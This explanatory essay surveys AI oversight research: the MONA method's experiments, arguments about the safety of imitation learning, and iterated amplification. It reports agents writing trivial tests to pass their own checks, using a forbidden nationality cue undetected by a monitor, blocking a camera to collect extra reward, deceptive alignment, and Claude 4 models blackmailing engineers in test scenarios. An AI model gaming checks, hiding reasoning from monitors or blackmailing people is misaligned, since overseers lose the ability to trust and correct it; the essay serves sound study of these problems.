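The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks that an agent stumbles into. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second, because its first two rewards add up to 9 rather than −9, and ends up with −91. The short-sighted agent reaches the higher total by luck, and it could likewise take a harmless-looking step that happens to set up a hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that MONA excludes any particular class of hacks. They argue that an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by optimising for it.

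### An agent that sets its own exam

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent read a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded each test for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup imitates developers depending on an AI system to help measure its own work.

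Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained ten agents with each method. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards training the test-writing step.

The ordinary agents learned to score highly on their own tests, but their programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA's agents scored lower on their own tests but much better on the researchers' tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned any list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agents' programs usually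 returned a constant.

The difference had begun to show earlier, while both agents were still writing mostly genuine solutions. When the problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a single space.

Trivial tests are still correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA's agents avoided them. Daniel Filan raised this when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers, on his AI safety research podcast AXRP (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). Lindner thought the grader probably slightly favored more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the grader a fair stand-in for a person who can't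 fully assess the tests but would still find ten copies of the same test odd.

The result therefore depends on the overseer scoring preparation for a hack slightly lower than honest work, which is a weaker requirement than recognising the hack.

Some agents also found a single-step hack, a program with a separate rule for each test that returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't discourage this, but the penalty for long programs did, because having a rule for every test makes the program long.

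### Loan decisions with a forbidden cue

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

The researchers invented the applications so that an agent could earn more points by using the forbidden cue, nationality. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The legitimate cue, whether income exceeded expenses, gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

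Under ordinary training, nationality influenced the agents' decisions without the monitor detecting it. The agents' scores averaged more than 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA's agents reached scores of about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect them. Each method had five training runs.

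The researchers also checked whether the ordinary agents' hack took two steps. They had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions using the agents' summaries. Early in training, the copy did about as well as the agents, so their performance came mostly from the summaries. Later the agents did clearly better than the copy, because their two steps had adapted to each other.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agents still didn't mention nationality, and it still influenced their decisions. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. If they are right, developers can't prevent hidden reasoning just by leaving the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

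Lindner was surprised that MONA's agents made such good decisions, since nothing in their training rewarded a useful summary. The applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agents could repeat nearly everything relevant. With long documents, the overseer would also have to give more approval to summaries that included the right information. He also thought that with stronger training of the decision step, the agents might have picked up on traces of nationality accidentally left in the summaries.

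### A camera that a box can block

The third experiment replaced the language model with a simple agent on a 4 × 4 board, which made longer tasks practical. The board has two boxes and a hole in one corner. The researchers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole, but the reward is 1 point for each box, minus 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn double the reward.

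Most moves on this board earn no immediate reward, so a short-sighted agent needs approval to guide it. The researchers computed a policy that does the task as intended, then based the approval for each move on the reward this policy would collect afterward. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because this policy would not have gone on to push in a second box.

With this approval, an agent that looked one step ahead learned the intended behaviour. As the researchers let agents look further ahead, the agents began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took only a few moves and eventually from every starting position.

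The researchers already had a perfect expert and could have trained the agent to copy it. To address this objection, they added random errors to the approval. Agents with noisy approval had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but over a range of horizons they still did it properly without blocking the camera. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example of such a range and said the noise did much less harm than he had expected. He also called random errors a fairly benign case. An overseer who consistently overrates the moves that prepare a hack would be a bigger problem, and the experiment did not test this.

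The researchers repeated the test with a neural network, averaging ten runs per method, and got the same contrast. They then used MONA to train a network that always blocked the camera, and the network unlearned this behaviour. This is evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces. If MONA only made agents less likely to discover the hack, it could not have corrected an agent that already used the hack.

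In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried various ways of cooperating and then went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA's agents did. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, which was more complicated than in the other experiments. The three successful environments were designed so that a multi-step hack would be rewarded, so they don't show how often such hacks would appear in ordinary training.

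### Choosing the horizon and the size of a step

The camera experiment used a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, called $M$-step myopia. The agent counts the rewards of the next $M$ steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j\right] + r^A$$

In this notation, $M = 1$ gives MONA, and setting $M$ to the length of the whole task gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a discount factor, $M$ cuts off later rewards completely. When $M$ exceeds 1, however, those rewards can still affect the present action indirectly, because how the agent behaves two steps from now depends on rewards three steps from now.

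When the researchers changed the board so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

They also have to decide what counts as one step. For an agent that works on a computer, a step could be a mouse click or a day's work. Larger steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room to hack within a step, which MONA doesn't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Lindner gives the example of a research agent that would normally work for a day before anyone scores the result. Under MONA, it might work for an hour before the overseer judges whether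 its approach is promising.

### Six ways to arrive at approval

The method's safety depends largely on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possibilities, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action. | The agent can't learn plans that she would be unable to carry out. |
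| 2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. | The agent can't learn plans whose benefits she doesn't see. |
| 3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. | The forecaster may foresee a high score without telling her that a hack will produce it. |
| 4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result. | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without realising it. |
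| 5. She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result. | Every hack that works in the simulator pays again. |
| 6. She lets the agent finish the task in reality and passes the reward back to each action. | This is ordinary reinforcement learning. |

Further down the table, approval depends less on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer and more on what actually happens. This lets the agent learn better strategies than the overseer would have thought of, but also worse ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and the two language-model experiments used it.

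In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the prices serve as forecasts. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent consults one. Traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high score because it lets nationality affect the decision. Since they earn money by being right, they would bet on a high score and have no reason to mention the problem. The overseer would see a forecast of a high score and approve of the summary.

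Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth option in the loan experiment. Instead of rating the summary, they had an untrained copy of the model make the decision and used the decision's score as the approval. The training was still short-sighted, and the copy never changed, so the agent could not coordinate with its own later behaviour. But it could learn to write summaries that led the copy to profitable decisions. Changing an applicant's nationality changed the decisions, which showed that the hacking had returned. Short-sighted training alone is therefore not enough. Approval also has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

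An overseer who only imagines the future can make a similar mistake. Filan, drawing on Ngo's objections to myopic training, described an AI system that designs chemicals and happens to make one that leaves people pleasantly woozy. The overseer predicts that she would approve of the chemical after taking it, so she approves of it now. Training would gradually push the system towards more intoxicating chemicals, even without any planning by the system. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in this scenario.

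Filan said the danger arises when an overseer foresees the high reward but doesn't see that the path to it is bad. She won't approve of the preparations for the reward if she doesn't foresee it, or if she foresees it and understands how it would come about. Lindner thought a person who thinks a plan through would rarely foresee the reward without seeing what was wrong with the path, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce this combination. It also seems plausible when an agent delegates work, since an overseer might know that a contractor will deliver what the agent has ordered, but not how.

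The rule against using real outcomes can have exceptions. In a discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the method, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a web-browsing agent see the immediate result of each click. If she approved of a click on "Menu" when the agent should have been booking a table, she can then see the mistake and approve of going back. Shah thought this small amount of hindsight was safe and would prevent many silly errors.

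### Process supervision and hindsight

MONA resembles process supervision, in which a rater scores each step of an AI system's work instead of only the final answer. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the term "process supervision" has changed its meaning. Lindner recalled that some researchers once used it for exactly what MONA does, but by 2025 it usually meant scoring each step and training the system to maximise the sum of the scores.

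That sum brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. The agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, which can make a bad strategy harder to detect. In both language-model experiments, the ordinary agents received a score for their first step, so they were trained with process supervision in this later sense, but they still hacked. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar result in a coding experiment, where rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor delayed its gaming of a flawed set of tests but didn't remove the incentive.

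Shah separates two choices a developer has to make: whether the feedback judges the process or the outcome, and whether later rewards count towards earlier actions. MONA's experiments kept the feedback the same and changed only the second, so they isolate the effect of short-sighted training.

Farquhar and colleagues also compare MONA with Liang and colleagues' method of rating advice after a simulated outcome. That method discourages flattery, but it makes approval depend on outcomes, and the loan experiment showed how this can make multi-step hacks possible again. For very capable future systems, Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep basing approval on the overseer's foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help.

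How much this matters depends on what the agent can influence. Liang and colleagues' chatbot couldn't change the televisions it recommended, but an agent that runs a company for a month could change the accounts the judge relies on.

### Approving of more than the expert would do

A developer who wants an agent to use only strategies that people understand could train it to copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do at least as well as copying an expert under ideal conditions. If the approval for an action exactly equals the reward that the expert would go on to collect after it, an agent that maximises immediate reward plus approval earns at least as much as the expert in every situation.

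For example, an expert driver always turns left at a certain junction and gets home in 30 minutes. She can tell that she would get home in 25 if she were put on the road to the right. A perfect imitator would turn left like her, while an agent trained on her approval would turn right and could make a similar improvement at every junction. If the approval came from a perfect driver instead, the agent would drive perfectly too.

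The proof assumes that the expert's forecasts are accurate, and it measures success by the stated reward, which may be flawed. The advantage over imitation is also modest in principle, since each choice is only one step better than what the expert would have done. Lindner was still optimistic about its practical value. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself, so his approval could train an agent to propose better research than he does.

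Demonstrations might have been enough in all three experiments. The model would have learned to program from a collection of correct programs, and the well-behaved policy on the board could have served as a demonstrator. MONA becomes more attractive when people can recognise a better action than they would have taken. The experiments did not measure that advantage, because they did not include a learner trained by imitation.

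The limit on MONA's performance is easiest to see in Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce this move, because an overseer would not have foreseen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He recalled that Lee and the commentators had taken the move seriously as soon as they saw it, and he suggested training a Go program on the judgements of a good amateur to see how far it would surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that such a program could become much stronger than people, though it would still miss some exceptional moves.

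### An overseer that has to be learned

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy the researchers knew to be good, which no real overseer can offer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the approval is learned instead.

Heath first checked the results that Google DeepMind had released for the neural-network version. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. After MONA's training, they never blocked it and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original training runs.

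Heath then trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to a hack. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath points out that an agent that nearly always fails has little chance to hack. The pilot runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or started to block the camera. The classifiers also needed examples of hacks to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise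 a hack.

### When the method is worth its cost

A MONA agent will almost always score lower on the developers' measure than an agent trained to maximise that measure. In the coding experiment, MONA's programs scored lower but were actually better. When the measure is accurate, as in Go, a lower score means worse performance. Developers who use MONA would therefore give up performance they can see for safety they may have no way to check.

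Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those systems did limited harm when they hacked their rewards, and developers could usually detect and correct the problem, so improving the monitoring made more sense. The exception was when a safety property was so important that developers couldn't accept even rare, disguised failures, and they didn't fully trust their monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to treatment with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. They expected MONA to become more worthwhile as AI systems became more capable and their mistakes harder to recognise or undo.

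An agent trained with MONA might still have acquired a goal from some other source, and might choose an action now to commit itself to pursuing that goal later. MONA's training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but may not remove the tendency either.

Lindner pointed out that ordinary RLHF for chatbots, which usually optimizes one reply at a time, is already close to MONA. The choice between the methods arises mainly for agents that carry out long tasks. The team had hoped to test MONA on more realistic tasks of this kind, but at the time it was hard to make any multi-step reinforcement learning work with language models. By the time of the interview, Lindner thought such tests had become much easier. Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would run them.

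Farquhar and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) listed MONA among Google DeepMind's research on oversight but reported no new experiments with it. They described it as an alternative to the team's usual approach of strengthening the overseer. Most of the recent effort had gone into having AI systems debate each other before a judge.

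## Imitation alone: the case for copying people, and its limits

An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making an action look better to its overseer than it is. Pure imitation removes that incentive because no overseer rates the learner's actions, although the learner may still copy people's flattery and dishonesty.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to the largest risk, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to justify every step of the scenario.

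Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns only threats to humanity's survival, and a faithful copy of a fraudster will still commit fraud. The argument also covers only systems that copy humans. That excludes most leading chatbots of 2026, which have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and any models that copy those chatbots. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term far more dangerous than systems that copy humans, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

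### Could an imitator develop goals of its own?

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe how some part of an imitator might acquire a goal and take over its behaviour. Two come from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and produces only a plan. To predict a factory manager's emails, for example, an imitator might work out how she would get computers built. That plan is a set of numbers in memory, and nothing gets built unless something sends the emails. The imitator sends only the emails it predicts she would send. This answer is convincing because being able to model someone's planning doesn't give the imitator a reason to use that ability for anything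 else.

Yudkowsky's older objection, from 2008, is that a good predictor has to choose what to pay attention to, and the part that makes these choices might seize more computers to achieve its goal of accurate prediction. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a single calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. The simplest model of the choices' effects therefore covers only that calculation. A model in which the choices also affect the rest of the world needs extra rules to connect them to a particular machine, and the part has never observed any effect outside the calculation.

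That answer works best for a system that learns about its actions only from experience, but a language model also learns from text about computers and AI training. In the reward-seeking experiments on o3, documents about the model's grader changed how it wrote code. This suggests that text can supply the missing connection, although o3 is not a pure imitator.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible learner trained to copy human decisions should come to approximate the planning behind them. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the objection, "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore adopt the simpler rule and pursue X more thoroughly than a human would.

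They reply that human behaviour never looks like this. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper still doesn't take over the world to make sure the paper is good. The learner also has to explain all its data, and a rule under which people behave as usual except in a few special situations is more complicated than one without exceptions. This argument deals well with the extreme case, but it is less reassuring about an imitator that is only somewhat more single-minded than its demonstrators, in situations the data barely cover.

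The hardest objection to dismiss comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A network might contain a part that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. It would make the network imitate people well during training, so that training left it unchanged, and then pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also doubt that such a part would come to see itself as existing in a world that continues after the next training update.

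Their other reply is about what training would do to the deceptive part. The network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the deceptive part is useful only for letting that answer through every time, and a fixed setting could do that just as well.

Cohen and Hutter write, "A rock could do that." Training would make the network more accurate by repurposing the deceptive part's parameters, which would gradually remove that part whatever it did. They hedge this reply, the least secure of their answers, because it depends on the network's design, such as whether the two parts share parameters.

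### Stories and distant deceivers

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI whose recent output looks like the opening of a story about a superintelligence. It then continues the story, including the part where the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, even with their keyboards connected to the internet, so an imitation of an author doesn't either.

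This argument is persuasive about extinction, but writers do know how to write a character who blackmails someone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give roughly this explanation for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. In their view, the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI characters from ordinary text.

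Christiano's objection, one of the six, is that a predictor weighing very many explanations of its data might give significant weight to one in which distant intelligent beings broadcast the data and add a few well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. He considers this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth manipulating, and that an explanation that includes the same random choice but not the beings is simpler. If it were not simpler, they argue, we should also suspect that such beings are producing our own experiences.

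### When the best copy is a failure

All these replies depend on the imitator imitating well. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano examined what happens when it can't. The essay is about a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Like Cohen and Hutter, he found imitation attractive because a copycat won't plan to take over the world unless its user would. But he concluded that the approach is seriously flawed, because people and machines have different abilities.

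His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks. The demonstrator stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the demonstrator does. If the robot also succeeds 95% of the time, it matches the demonstrator only when both fail, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of paired attempts. If it fails every time, it matches the demonstrator in 5% of them, so by this measure the best imitation is never to stack the blocks.

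The usual imitation objective has the same flaw. The robot cannot stack quickly and no demonstration shows slow stacking, so it can improve its score only by failing more often. A person rating its attempts would give a good mark to a tower it built slowly, even though she would never build one that way herself.

A weak assistant that copies skilled people can also start something it can't finish. A skilled programmer may delete old code because she knows how to write a better version. An assistant that copies the deletion but can't write the replacement leaves the program broken, and its errors then compound.

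In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that training on approval suits weak learners, because they are unlikely to fool the person judging them, while imitation suits learners powerful enough to copy people. Real systems are better at some things than others, so a system may be able to manipulate its judge before it can imitate her.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's partial solution is for the demonstrator to adapt to the learner. Hugh and Arthur, the person and the AI system from his earlier essays, both attempt a task. Eva, another AI system, tries to tell which attempt came from whom. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

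In the blocks example, Eva would soon learn that a tower built in three seconds is Hugh's. Hugh therefore slows down to ten seconds, which Arthur can match. Arthur can't just knock the blocks over, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva would recognise a failure as Arthur's. So Arthur has to learn to build the slow tower, without anyone having to score how good it is.

This works only if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in some way that doesn't let Eva tell them apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it can be much weaker than the abilities of either one. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move.

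Playing the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano proposes that the system usually carries out Arthur's action but sometimes pauses. When it pauses, Hugh studies the situation and chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's proposal. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1. If she is wrong, the scores are reversed. Because Hugh never reads Arthur's proposal, the proposal can't mislead or threaten him, as it could in the approval-directed version.

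Hugh still has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which may require AI help. Eva and Arthur also need to be about equally capable. To use all of Arthur's abilities, developers would have to start with what both he and Hugh can do and build up in stages. Christiano was less sure this would work than he was for approval-directed agents. Without such a scheme, he thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising a score, such as a person's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, which would make training depend on a judge again.

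Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argues that copying people is already a dominant way to train machines, since translation systems copy translators and image recognition systems copy the people who label pictures. He expected that these methods might stop working as they scaled up, rather than become dangerous, and that developers would then replace or supplement them. This limits Cohen and Hutter's argument in practice, because the safety of imitation doesn't help if developers move on to something else.

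### How far an imitator can surpass people

An imitator can outperform the people it copies even if they could have come up with all of its ideas themselves. An imitator running at 50 times human speed would do a year's work in about a week, provided it could accurately imitate a whole year of work. Developers can also run many copies at once, and a single copy can combine the skills of different people, such as a chemist and a lawyer.

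It can also average out people's mistakes. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. An imitator that gives each answer as often as the experts do will be right 70% of the time, but one that always gives the most common answer will be right about 84% of the time, more often than any of the experts. Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, as with users' ratings of GPT-4o.

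Imitation does not push a system to do better than its best demonstrator. A Go program that copies strong players assigns very little probability to a winning move that all of them would reject. It might produce that move once in a thousand runs, but the developers would have to add a judge or an outcome reward to identify the move as good.

People also keep learning. A scientist who starts a project without the necessary skills may acquire them within two years. A copy of her present behaviour can do the same only if it also reproduces how she learns, over a period much longer than most demonstrations. Developers could add a separate method of continuous learning, but if that method rewards anything other than accurate imitation, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies to the result. Christiano hoped to make imitators more capable by letting the demonstrator use AI help.

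Running imitators fast and in large numbers makes them more useful but weakens the safety argument. No single person has ever gained control over humanity, but an individual's demonstrations can't show how a million fast workers with the same aims would behave.

### Copying conduct and copying reasons

An imitator also has to behave well in situations its examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far good examples carry over to such situations, using the kind of scenario in which Claude 4 had used blackmail. They gave a model a goal that it could achieve unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

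They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. The model learned by copying these examples, although Claude had written them rather than people. The rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI more often explained the ethical reasons for its actions.

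| Examples used for training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most informative. The user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the model could not have copied the right action from them. They also improved the model's results on a broader set of tests more than examples that closely resembled the scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate was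 19%.

The researchers also tried selecting examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked even worse than selecting examples in which the AI resisted temptation. They think the preference model was bad at evaluating such situations.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully constructed set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents.

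OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither. The documents included the AIs' reasons for their choices. All three models then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. Training on the documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. But on more realistic conversations, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same, and in tests with agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

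The experiments differ in their documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that examples of good conduct can teach a narrow habit, and that adding reasons can help a model apply the lesson more broadly but doesn't guarantee it. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues at the same company published their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

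Poor generalisation is a problem for Cohen and Hutter's argument too. They expect an advanced imitator to copy people well, but no one can demonstrate what a person would do with the power to take over the world. The imitator would have to infer this from how people behave with much less power.

Written reasons may also differ from the reasoning that produces a model's behaviour, and examples can directly show a model only the reasoning that someone has put into words. Kutasov and colleagues' examples contained explanations addressed to the user, with the model's separate reasoning mode switched off. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

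## Amplified overseers: judges who use AI help to give approval

A person can't demonstrate a task she can't do, and her ratings are of little use if she can't follow the work. Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page flood defence plan for a town council. A councillor can tell whether the plan is clear, but not whether the flood wall would hold. If training rewards the system for winning her approval, it learns to write plans that look sound to councillors, whether or not they are.

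One proposed solution is to give her AI assistants, which could check the river data, recalculate the costs and look for mistakes. She would then use their findings to rate the plan. A person with this kind of help is called an amplified overseer. The assistants are often copies of the system in training, so their help should improve as the system does.

### Two rounds of the loop

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human H who answers questions with access to a model M. In iterated amplification, developers train M on a signal from Amp(M), give the improved M back to H, and repeat. H mainly splits questions into smaller ones and combines the answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes this as specifying a goal by demonstrating how to break up a task, without labelled data or a reward function.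 When OpenAI proposed the method, it had run tests only on toy algorithmic problems.

Suppose the question is whether the town should build a flood wall, and the first model, M₀, can only look up facts and make simple estimates.

In round one, H works on smaller questions, such as how often the river will flood. She asks M₀ how many floods the town's records list for the past century and how much heavier the rain is likely to become. She concludes from the answers that the river will flood about once every 20 years. The developers collect many such conclusions and train a new model, M₁, to give them directly.

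In round two, H considers whether the wall should be built, and asks M₁ four questions. According to M₁'s answers, the river will flood once every 20 years, each flood would do £40 million of damage, and the wall would cost £60 million and last 50 years. She therefore expects 2.5 floods and £100 million of damage during the wall's lifetime, and recommends building it. The developers train M₂ on answers like this one, and M₂ can then help her with a larger question, such as how to divide the region's budget between flood defences and roads.

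H didn't have to look at rainfall in the second round because M₁ had learned to do what she and M₀ did together. If every question splits into four and training works perfectly, M₁ can do the work of four calls to M₀, M₂ the work of 16, and M₅ the work of 1,024, with a person's judgement at every level. H can't answer enough questions herself to train a large model, so M can also take her role some of the time.

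### Copying the overseer's answer or earning her rating

Amp(M) can produce two kinds of training signal:

| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What Amp(M) supplies | Its own answer to the question | A rating of M's answer |
| What M learns to write | The answer Amp(M) would have written | The answer Amp(M) would rate most highly |
| Result of perfect training | A tree of people who consult one another | People alternating with models that maximise approval |

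Imitative amplification is imitation learning from a demonstrator who has AI help. In approval-based amplification, a judge with AI help rates the model's answers. This is close to Christiano's plan, in which Hugh also rates actions with the help of assistants. The training is myopic because each rating covers a single answer. Hubinger suggests Deep TAMER or Deep COACH as possible algorithms.

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, imitative amplification would produce what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom has their own helpers, and so on, forming a tree. Hubinger sees an advantage in this because developers can choose and instruct the people in the tree. But choosing sensible people doesn't guarantee sensible decisions, since a large organisation of them can do things that none of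 them would have decided alone. The tree may also fail at problems that require sudden insight and can't be split into steps.

The result of approval-based amplification is harder to analyse. M₂ maximises the approval of H assisted by M₁, which learned to maximise the approval of H assisted by M₀. To show that the result is safe, developers would have to know how all these models behave when they are extremely good at earning approval.

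Approval may still lead to better ideas than imitation. Suppose M proposes flooding a meadow upstream instead of building the wall, and nobody in the tree of people would have thought of this. H and her helpers can check the proposal and rate it highly, whereas a perfect imitator would never make it. Ratings also remain useful when Amp(M) is far more capable than M. A weak model that tries to copy a much better answer may produce a useless fragment of it, like Christiano's robot that could copy only the failures. H can still reward the best answer M can give.

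The same training rewards a meadow scheme that only sounds good. The developers will soon notice if such schemes fail in the first heavy rain, but if they fail only in the kind of flood that comes every 20 years, approval-based training will for a long time look better than it is. Hubinger adds that a model trained to win H's approval may become more likely to hide facts from her when she inspects it, though it may also become a more informative helper.

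H could instead write her own answer first and then rate M's answer by how close it is to hers. In theory this brings back the tree of people. But she still has to read M's answer, which may change her mind about what counts as close. She would also have to mark down the meadow scheme because she hadn't thought of it.

### When the demonstrator searches for the best answer

The case for imitation assumes that H answers questions in an ordinary, human way. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, points out that nothing in the method requires this. H can have her helpers generate a vast number of possible answers, ask how good each one is, and submit the winner, which M then learns to copy. For a question $Y$, M ends up giving the answer

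$$X^* = \arg\max_X \, \text{rating}_{\text{Amp}(M)}(X, Y).$$

Approval-based training is another way to reach the same answer. M writes an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and training raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to the rating. With unlimited computation and perfect training, both methods find whichever answer Amp(M) rates most highly, even if that answer fools Amp(M).

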